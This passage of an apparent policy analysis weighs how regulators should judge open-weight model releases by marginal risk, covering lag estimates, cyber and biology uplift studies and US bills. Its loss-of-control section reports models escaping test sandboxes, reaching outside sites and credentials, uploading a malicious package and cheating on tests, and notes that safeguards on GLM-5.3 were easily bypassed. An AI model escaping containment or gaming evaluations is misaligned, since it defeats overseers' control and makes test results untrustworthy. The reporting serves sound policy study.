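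The warning that innovation will move overseas is partly a claim about the baseline. If American restrictions lead people to use Chinese open models instead, the restrictions remove less risk than they appear to. The objection to "premature" restrictions also seems close to NTIA's position, since it applies to restrictions imposed before there is evidence for them and leaves room for later ones.

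### The early case against open release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* a few months before Kapoor and colleagues published theirs. They agreed that openness had done far more good than harm so far, but worried that some models likely to appear in the near future might be dangerous enough for the risks of opening them to outweigh the benefits.

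Seger and colleagues doubted that experience with open-source software was a good guide. Flaws in ordinary software are often simple to fix, and most users want to install the fix. Flaws in an AI model take more work to study and are harder to fix, and a criminal who benefits from one has reason to keep the old version. Attackers can also modify a published model, so Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift toward attackers as models improved.

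They also argued that developers could provide many of the benefits in other ways. A company could give outside researchers special access, release a model in stages, or let the public take part in decisions about it. They admitted that these alternatives have shortcomings. For example, a researcher who depends on a company for access may lose it after publishing something that embarrasses the company.

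They recommended that developers and governments accept that some models will be too risky to publish, at least initially. They also recommended that developers assess how others might modify a model and consider alternatives to publication, that the field agree on standards for releasing each part of a model, and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high, possibly through licensing.

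Kapoor and colleagues later checked seven studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They gave Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks no credit for describing the existing risk, providing evidence of marginal risk, or stating its assumptions, but added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The two groups were also asking somewhat different questions, so a reader in early 2024 could agree with both. Kapoor and colleagues asked about the evidence on existing models, while Seger and colleagues asked what to do before much more capable ones arrived.

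Since then, the disagreement has narrowed. Two of Seger's coauthors, Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung, also worked with Williams on the 2025 study, which calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure and objects mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline. At least six of the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to such a comparison in some form. CFG has proposed a middle course that would tie a model's degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Most of the remaining objections concern what to compare a release with and what to do when the marginal risk is uncertain.

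### Many small increases

If each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. In a hypothetical case, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk at the time. Ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds 0.15 points. Every release is permitted, but together they raise the yearly chance to 2.5%.

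If the regulator instead measured every model against a fixed baseline, the original 1%, and allowed a total increase of one percentage point, it would approve the first six models and refuse the seventh, which would bring the increase to 1.05 points.

The moving baseline also lets developers game the test. A company whose model would add 0.3 points could publish a weaker version first, wait for it to become part of the baseline, and then publish the full model. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, raises this problem and points out that having many developers makes it worse. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%, although each company can say its own share was small.

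The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recognizes the problem and calls it "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify whether their baseline included existing AI models. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed shifting baselines among the field's unsolved problems.

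The main reply is that a fixed baseline also has serious faults. The Frontier Model Forum argued that it would hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. In the example, refusing the seventh model would leave the yearly risk at 1.9%, because the first six are already public. If a developer outside the regulator's reach then published an equivalent model, the refusal would achieve very little.

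This is a good reason for a regulator to cover as many developers as possible, but it doesn't justify ignoring the total increase in risk. The regulator could apply a marginal test to each release and also limit the total increase over a fixed period. Some companies already combine the two approaches. As of 2025, Anthropic first assessed a model's risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, but reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

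### Evidence that arrives after release

The fourth step of the framework is to provide evidence of the risk that open models add, and some of the best evidence is actual misuse. But nobody can observe misuse of a model before its release, and afterwards the developer cannot monitor the copies. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attack in 2024, but this was therefore weaker evidence than it would have been for a hosted service. Petropoulos and colleagues warned that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major incident.

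Defenders can reply that assessors can gather evidence before any crime occurs. They can test a model before release, retrain it as an attacker might, and study closed models that already have the same abilities. Such tests are imperfect, but a permit panel would have to rely on them too.

The disagreement is then about who should bear the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to consider further measures once research has reduced the uncertainty about a threat and shown a significant marginal risk. This places the burden largely on those who want restrictions, whereas a permit system places it on the developer. The choice may well decide the outcome for a model whose risk is hard to measure, though it makes little difference for one that is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

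### Decisions that cannot be undone

Seger and colleagues stressed that publication is permanent. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when the expected benefits of a release exceed its expected harm.

In another invented example, publishing a model would bring $80 million a year in benefits. It would also have a 90% chance of causing $10 million a year in harm and a 10% chance of causing $500 million a year. The expected harm is $59 million a year, so the expected net benefit is $21 million a year, or $105 million over five years.

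Suppose the developer waits a year and by then learns which case is true. If the harm is low, it publishes and gains $70 million in each of the remaining four years. If the harm is high, it never publishes. The expected gain is 90% of $280 million, or $252 million, which is much better than publishing at once.

The advantage depends on the developer learning something during the year. If it learned nothing, it would face the same choice with only four years left, and the expected gain would fall to $84 million. This somewhat supports NTIA's concern that a ban would limit evidence gathering. It also suggests that a regulator that delays a release should plan how to use the time, for example by having experts retrain and test the model while the developer offers it as a service.

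A regulator can also allow for mistakes by setting lower limits for open models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a margin of safety, such as a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. Developers would then have to withhold some models that would have been safe to publish. The marginal-risk framework can accommodate such a margin, since its sixth step requires assessors to state their uncertainty, but it does not specify the margin's size.

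### Models that should not have been published

The last objection is that the baseline may include models that should not have been published. If a careless company publishes a dangerous model, the next company can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds very little risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects using every available model as the baseline because some widely available models lack sufficient safeguards and can already cause significant harm.

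OpenAI released gpt-oss after deciding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, a standard that Petropoulos and colleagues described as a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, and those models became part of the baseline for later releases.

A marginal risk may also be small only because other people have already made a disaster likely. A reader of *Marginal risk is BS* gave an example with three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever succeeds first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with all three developers and 86.4% with only two, so the third adds less than three percentage points, although its project is as reckless as the others. The example is about building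 AI, not publishing weights, but the arithmetic would be similar for several dangerous releases.

Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues described a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could say its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable anyway.

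Defenders of the marginal test can reply that the dangerous model is already public, whether or not anyone approves. Leaving it out of the baseline would make the next release look more harmful than it is, and the public would lose a useful model for very little added safety. They are right about how much harm the next release would add.

However, developers will plan around a permit rule. If a bad release makes the next one easier to approve, companies have less reason to be careful and some reason to let a competitor go first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator could reduce this incentive by excluding from the baseline any model whose developer broke the rules or skipped the required tests. This would make most sense where the regulator has authority over most of the developers concerned,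 because if most of the dangerous releases came from outside its authority, the exclusion would mainly penalize the developers who obey it.

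## Evidence on how much risk a new open model adds

To judge a release by its marginal risk, a regulator would need to know how the new model compares with models already available, and how much a model that capable helps someone who wants to cause harm. Researchers have often compared models' abilities, but they have measured the help to attackers far less often. The evidence is strongest for hacking, weaker for biology and weakest for loss of control.

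### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. It tested GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

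The researchers also had the models attack simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no defenders, so the results are better evidence of how models compare than of whether one could break into a well-defended company.

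AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. CAISI, the US government's testing center, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but overall only level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months old.

The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), covers general ability. It measures each open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. A lag grows by a day every day until a better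 open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Open-weight models* that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models. This is at the long end of AISI's range. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The gap may have widened again after that jump, but it is hard to be sure because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

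Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. It puts open models 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, although Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, notes that the gap resets with each round of releases.

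All these figures depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is likely because developers can tune a model toward a public test or accidentally train it on the questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
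|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months for hacking, 6 overall |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability on the day of release | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

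The comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open models are further behind the best models in existence than the table shows. If a company launched a closed model with a new and dangerous ability today, anyone could probably download a similar model within two to ten months.

### Why a short lag cuts both ways

If a closed model has offered the same abilities for three months, a new open model adds little to what paying customers can already do. A short lag between closed and open releases therefore supports open developers' case in one respect.

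But it offers those abilities without a hosted service's supervision. For a criminal whom the closed services refuse or ban, the relevant baseline is the best model available for download. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy is not limited by any single task, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once.

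In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how much the difference in safeguards matters. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result. AISI has no such interest, and safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of the two open models either.

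Price also matters, because an attacker who pays less per attempt can make more of them. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The same release can add different amounts of risk under the two baselines. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on the index Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been public for 27 days when Ergo was published, scored 337. Ergo therefore added little general ability to what anyone could download. An open model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with 368, would add no general ability for Anthropic's customers but a good deal for people who can only use downloaded models.

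Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so a model with a lower overall score might still be better at hacking. A regulator would need to compare models on the danger in question, not just on overall scores.

The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected organizations. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organizations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to the public in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai itself held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access. A regulator that delayed an open release would give defenders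 more time, unless another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Hacking

Some of the clearest evidence of what an open model can do for an attacker comes from an experiment with Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes before shipping them to users, and the fixes contain clues to the flaws they repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use those clues in time. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using only information available when each version came out. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

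The setup cost far more, since the researchers spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, all of which failed. They told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the latest attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

The experiment did not measure marginal risk directly, because Ament and colleagues did not report how an older open model, or a person with ordinary tools, would have done on the same task. They said such attacks used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model. If that is right, GLM-5.3 is a big help to attackers who have neither. They made no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

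It is less clear how much harm has followed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. After a later run of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also noted that an attacker who can exploit Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

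He is right that a successful test is only part of an attack. But two months is a short time to see the effects of a model that criminals can use in private, and a rise in reported flaws is ambiguous because defenders look for flaws too.

Open models help defenders as well. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works better for a technology company with its own security engineers than for a hospital.

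An article in Lawfare went further and argued that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. This is true of anything GLM-5.3 can do, and publishing an equally capable model today would probably add little risk. The argument does not extend to more capable models. A model that could do to Chrome what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox would give attackers a capability that, on this evidence, they cannot yet download.

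### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, recruited in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups then worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks that resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

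Only 5.2% of the people with AI (about four) and 6.6% of those without (about five) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but that could also be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, and only about nine people finished, which is too few to tell which effect it had.

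The trial also tested only beginners. Someone with a biology degree might benefit more from a model because they could tell good advice from bad and carry it out, or benefit less because they would already know much of it.

AI has a much larger effect on tasks people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners difficult written problems related to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often did even better, which suggests that the beginners did not use them well. Together, the two studies suggest that practical skill in the laboratory was the main obstacle in 2025, and that written tests exaggerate how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

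Neither result is strong evidence about the risk from an open model released today. By April 2026, according to figures from Epoch AI, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on general ability (151.6) than GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI launched as the laboratory trial was ending. Open models have improved since. The trial also compared having AI with having none, whereas a regulator would need to know how much risk a new open model adds beyond those already available. Repeating the trial with current models would be expensive but more informative than another written test.

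### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI came closer to measuring the marginal risk of a single release when it prepared to publish gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers Wallace and colleagues assumed that someone with skill and money would retrain the model for harm, so they retrained it themselves to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then compared the result with a closed model and with other open models.

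The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to it without special retraining.

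That comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the other models had not had the same treatment. An outside index also supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was not ahead of its open rivals. Epoch AI gives the larger version a general score of 140.8, compared with 145.8 for an open model that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier.

OpenAI asked outside experts, including the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, to review its method. OpenAI reports that they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI itself made the final decision on the release.

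Besides having the moving baseline that Petropoulos and colleagues criticized, the study tested only what Wallace and colleagues' own methods could get out of gpt-oss in 2025. Published weights are permanent, so people can apply better methods to them for years. OpenAI's skill at training models makes this less worrying, since few attackers could have done better at the time.

The same test would be less reassuring for a model much more capable than any other open model.

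### Loss of control and the Kimi K3 incident

OpenAI's study did not test whether retraining would make gpt-oss harder to control. The public evidence on this danger consists mostly of incidents in which models did things their testers had not intended.

In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, during a test of its hacking ability. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that the model examined the network settings, found that it could reach some outside websites, and looked up the answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without attacking anyone.

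Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the hole in the sandbox but said that Kimi K3 had exploited it because the model lacked the guardrails of other leading models. The sandbox came from AISI's free testing software. AISI called the company's claims about the software inaccurate and irresponsible, and said that users have to configure it for their own needs. The company replied that it had used the default settings. The dispute affects how much of the incident should be attributed to the model, since a hole left open by default is much easier to exploit than a sandbox that has been properly secured.

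Closed models were involved in worse incidents that summer. 衡宇 reports that in July, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and reached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that several Claude models had gained internet access because an outside company had misconfigured the tests. In one case, a model read a real organization's database and uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Meta had a similar problem with a test environment. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026) compares Kimi K3 to a student who notices that the teacher has left the exam answers on a table.

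Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 also broke its instructions during tests by the security company Irregular. On this evidence, Singer's claim that Kimi K3 was less restrained than its rivals is hard to accept. A handful of incidents in different test environments cannot establish which models are more prone to such behavior. But they give regulators a reason to check test results carefully, because a model that looks up the answers will seem more capable than it is.

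None of these reports describes a model copying its own weights to another computer or resisting shutdown, so the behavior they document falls short of AI escaping human control. They can't be used to quantify how much one more open model would add to that risk.

Such incidents are also harder to count for open models. Anthropic found its cases by searching records of more than 140,000 of its own test runs. If a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 got out of a badly configured sandbox, Moonshot would learn of it only if the person running it noticed and chose to report it, as Frontier Security did.

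## Where a tier rule and a marginal-risk test give different answers

Even with good evidence about a model, a regulator's decision depends on what the law requires it to measure. A tier rule requires the regulator to assess how dangerous the model is, while a marginal-risk test requires it to assess how much the release changes what people can do. The two usually give the same answer, because releasing a harmless model rarely changes much and releasing a very dangerous one often does. The table shows where they differ.

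| | Release adds little to what people can download | Release adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Both favor publication. Example: one more small translation model | The tier rule allows publication, but the marginal-risk test counts against it. Example: the first downloadable model that can redesign a dangerous virus |
| High tier | The tier rule restricts publication, but the marginal-risk test favors it. Example: a second model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 | Both count against publication. Example: the first open model that can reliably break into Google Chrome |

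### A high-tier model with a public equal

Suppose an American company finishes a model that matches GLM-5.3 on every hacking test. Anyone can already download GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. Under RAAIA, the new model would be in Tier 3 because of its hacking ability, and an application to publish it would do badly on the five criteria about control. But RAAIA exempts existing systems, so if GLM-5.3 came out before the law took effect, people could keep using it while the company could not publish its own model.

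Refusing the permit would protect very few people, because a criminal who could not get the new model would download GLM-5.3 instead. Some of the businesses that had hoped for an American alternative would also download GLM-5.3.

The best reason to refuse would be that the two models differ in some way the tests missed, such as price. Suppose the new model could attempt the same attack for $100, and each attempt had a 5% chance of success. A gang with $10,000 could make 100 attempts instead of 10, and its chance of succeeding at least once would rise from about 40% to over 99%. A model that ran on a laptop instead of a rented server would also reach more people. If the regulator checked these things and found no important difference, it would have little reason to block this release.

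### A lower-tier model that is the first of its kind

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model on genetic sequences with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and it is the first downloadable model that can redesign a dangerous virus. RAAIA would at first put the model in Tier 1 because its training used so little computing power. The monthly tests that might reveal the danger apply only from Tier 2 up, so nobody would have to look for it.

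The later proposals would not cover this model either. RAIA exempts narrow systems and inexpensive training runs. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models trained with far more computing power, so the secretary of commerce could not issue an emergency order against the laboratory, however strong the evidence.

Others have raised parts of this problem. NTIA noted in its 2024 review that open models might give more people access to biological design tools. Robins, the reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, saw "a potentially huge hole" in RAAIA's tiers because a powerful model built for a narrow task might turn out to have broad abilities. Mowshowitz had also considered this but doubted that a narrow purpose would spare a developer many of the requirements. The virus model poses a simpler problem, since its narrow ability is itself dangerous.

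A marginal-risk test would count heavily against publishing the virus model, but only if somebody applied it. Requiring an assessment from everyone who publishes a model would burden thousands of harmless projects. It would be more practical to adjust the tiers, for example by setting a much lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, although some small laboratories would then have to pay for tests that found nothing.

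### Baselines already written into law

Some legal texts already contain a baseline without using the word. California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but it does not require them to get permission to publish weights.

California's SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" to include "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The assistance must pose a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The definition excludes information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from something "other than a foundation model".

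Under this clause, the baseline for information is therefore what people could find in books, on websites and in other sources that are not foundation models. A developer need not count the risk from a recipe that anyone can look up in a library, but must count it if the only other public source is an open-weight model, even one equal to the developer's own.

The exclusion is narrow in other ways. If a model assembles facts from 200 scientific papers into a working procedure, the papers probably do not contain the same information in a substantially similar form, so the exclusion would not apply. It also covers only information, so it leaves out a model that carries out a cyberattack on its own or escapes its developer's control.

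The law covers only harm to which the model would "materially contribute". This phrase more naturally refers to what the model did in the incident than to whether a criminal could have used another model. On that reading, a model that supplied the crucial step contributed to the harm even if another model could have supplied it. A developer might also argue that the availability of another model makes its own model's contribution immaterial.

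The FRONTIER Act repeats California's exclusion almost word for word but changes the clause on weapons. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list.

Developers can now argue that GLM-5.3's help with hacking is available to the public, because anyone can download the model. If so, a new model that gave the same help would fall outside the weapons clause, and nobody would need to consider the exclusion.

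This reading would give the words "other than a foundation model" almost no effect. The exclusion is about information, which matters mainly for the weapons clause, since the rest of the definition covers things a model does without human oversight or control. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The stricter reading is also imperfect, because it would make the exclusion largely repeat the weapons clause. But repetition is a smaller fault than one clause defeating another, so a court would probably decide that an equal open model does not count.

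The developer could cite the sponsors' summary. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the definition excludes "publicly accessible information." The summary does not mention the limit on foundation models. A court would normally give the bill's text more weight, but Congress could avoid the argument by repeating the limit in the weapons clause.

California's vetoed SB 1047 was more generous to open developers. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it did not count harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a "covered model" or a version of one. Until 2027, a newly trained model would have been covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A company with a $300 million model could therefore have pointed to an open model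 that cost $60 million and provided the same information.

| Text | Sources that count as the baseline | Does an equal open model count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Anything an ordinary person can reasonably access, except covered models and versions of them | Yes, if it was too small or cheap to be covered |
| SB 53 (law since 2025) | Public sources other than foundation models | No |
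| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Public sources other than foundation models, though the weapons clause is less clear | Probably not |

Leaving foundation models out of the baseline prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, but it also means that the tenth of ten equal models counts as just as dangerous as the first. Under SB 53, the developer then has to do some extra assessment and disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same definition helps determine whether the secretary can stop a release, so the public could lose a useful model for little gain in safety.

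The definition also weakens the argument that the secretary should lift an emergency order once other websites host copies of the model. Those copies are foundation models too, so the information they provide would not count as publicly accessible.

### Tiers measured against the frontier

RAAIA also compares models, placing those "at or very near the frontier of AI development" in Tier 3. This resembles a marginal-risk test, but the frontier includes closed models, whereas the risk added by publishing weights depends largely on the best model people can already download. The wording might even cover models that companies have built but not released.

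The table gives invented scores on a test of some dangerous ability to show when the difference matters.

| Best closed model | Best open model | New open model | Very near the frontier? | Gain over the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 82 | Probably not | 2 |
| 100 | 80 | 97 | Yes | 17 |
| 100 | 97 | 97 | Yes | 0 |
| 150 | 80 | 120 | No | 40 |

The frontier wording works fairly well while open models are moderately behind closed ones, as in the top two rows. When open models have almost caught up, it can put a model in Tier 3 that adds nothing to what people can already download. It can also miss a large jump in what people can download if closed models are far ahead, and RAAIA would then have to rely on its other ground for Tier 3, a capability that could pose major security risks.

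The drafters chose the frontier wording because of uncertainty about what the newest models can do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts a similar distinction between models behind the frontier, whose risks are increasingly well understood, and frontier models, whose risks may be new and unfamiliar. This is a good reason to be careful with the first model to reach a given level of capability, but a weaker reason to restrict an equally capable model months later, after people have had time to study the first.

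SB 53 also tracks the frontier, because by January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to keep the law's definition of "frontier model" up to date. If each update raised the threshold, a model could drop out of the law while remaining just as dangerous. The legislature acknowledged a similar problem when it found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

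According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration's voluntary framework of August 2026 is also limited to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". But Tech Brew reported that the administration's pre-release review would cover only closed models.

Neither a tier rule nor a marginal-risk test supports exempting open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights does not make it less dangerous, and it usually adds more risk than offering the same model as a service. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes both banning these models and exempting them. It argues that developers should reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

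### Weighing benefits against risks

Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organizations would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. The result could depend on whether they counted all of the model's benefits and risks or only those it adds beyond what is already available.

Suppose a hypothetical model would bring its users $500 million a year in benefits and create $100 million a year in expected harm. An equivalent model is already public, so releasing this one would add only $5 million in benefits and $8 million in expected harm a year.

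| What the organization compares | Benefits | Harm | Which is larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benefits with all harm | $500 million | $100 million | Benefits |
| Added benefits with added harm | $5 million | $8 million | Harm |
| All benefits with added harm | $500 million | $8 million | Benefits |
| Added benefits with all harm | $5 million | $100 million | Harm |

The top two comparisons are at least consistent. The other two could tempt advocates, since a developer could compare all of its model's benefits with only the added harm, and an opponent could do the reverse. The bill's wording fits the top row best because it refers to the benefits and risk of the model rather than of its release. But an organization that followed that row would approve a model whose release does slightly more harm than good.

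The defensive value of an open model also depends on which models are already available. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and its cosigners argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This argument is strong when attackers have better models than defenders can get. When an equally capable open model is already available, defenders can use it, so a second one adds less to defense as well as to attack.

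### Who must prove what

Suppose one group of testers finds that a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon, and another finds that it does not. Under RAAIA, the applicant must satisfy a panel, which could refuse the permit because the question is unresolved. Robins approved of this, saying the bill's structure favors refusal when officials disagree. RAIA also puts the burden on the developer, through its audit requirement.

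Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could publish the model unless the secretary acted. To keep a provisional order in place after a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it and give the company all the information behind the decision. The secretary would have to show only an imminent risk of a disaster, but two conflicting test results might not be enough, and the company could then publish the weights.

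*Congress moves at tech pace* says that the process "looks real", partly because the government carries the burden, but that burden is lighter than it sounds. The secretary could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final decision. A court could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The court could then overturn the final order only if the order was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under that standard, a reasonable decision generally stands even if the judge would have decided differently.

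In practice, developers may not know what they need to prove. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, says the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". When the criteria are unspecified, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials compared the model with anything already available.

A marginal-risk test also requires somebody to prove the baseline. The developer could reasonably have to prove that an equal model is already public, because it knows its own model and can download the other. The government may have intelligence about attackers, so it is better placed to show that a difference between the two models would matter to them. CFG would leave more of the burden on developers, because it wants models opened only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated".

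### Adding marginal risk to a permit decision

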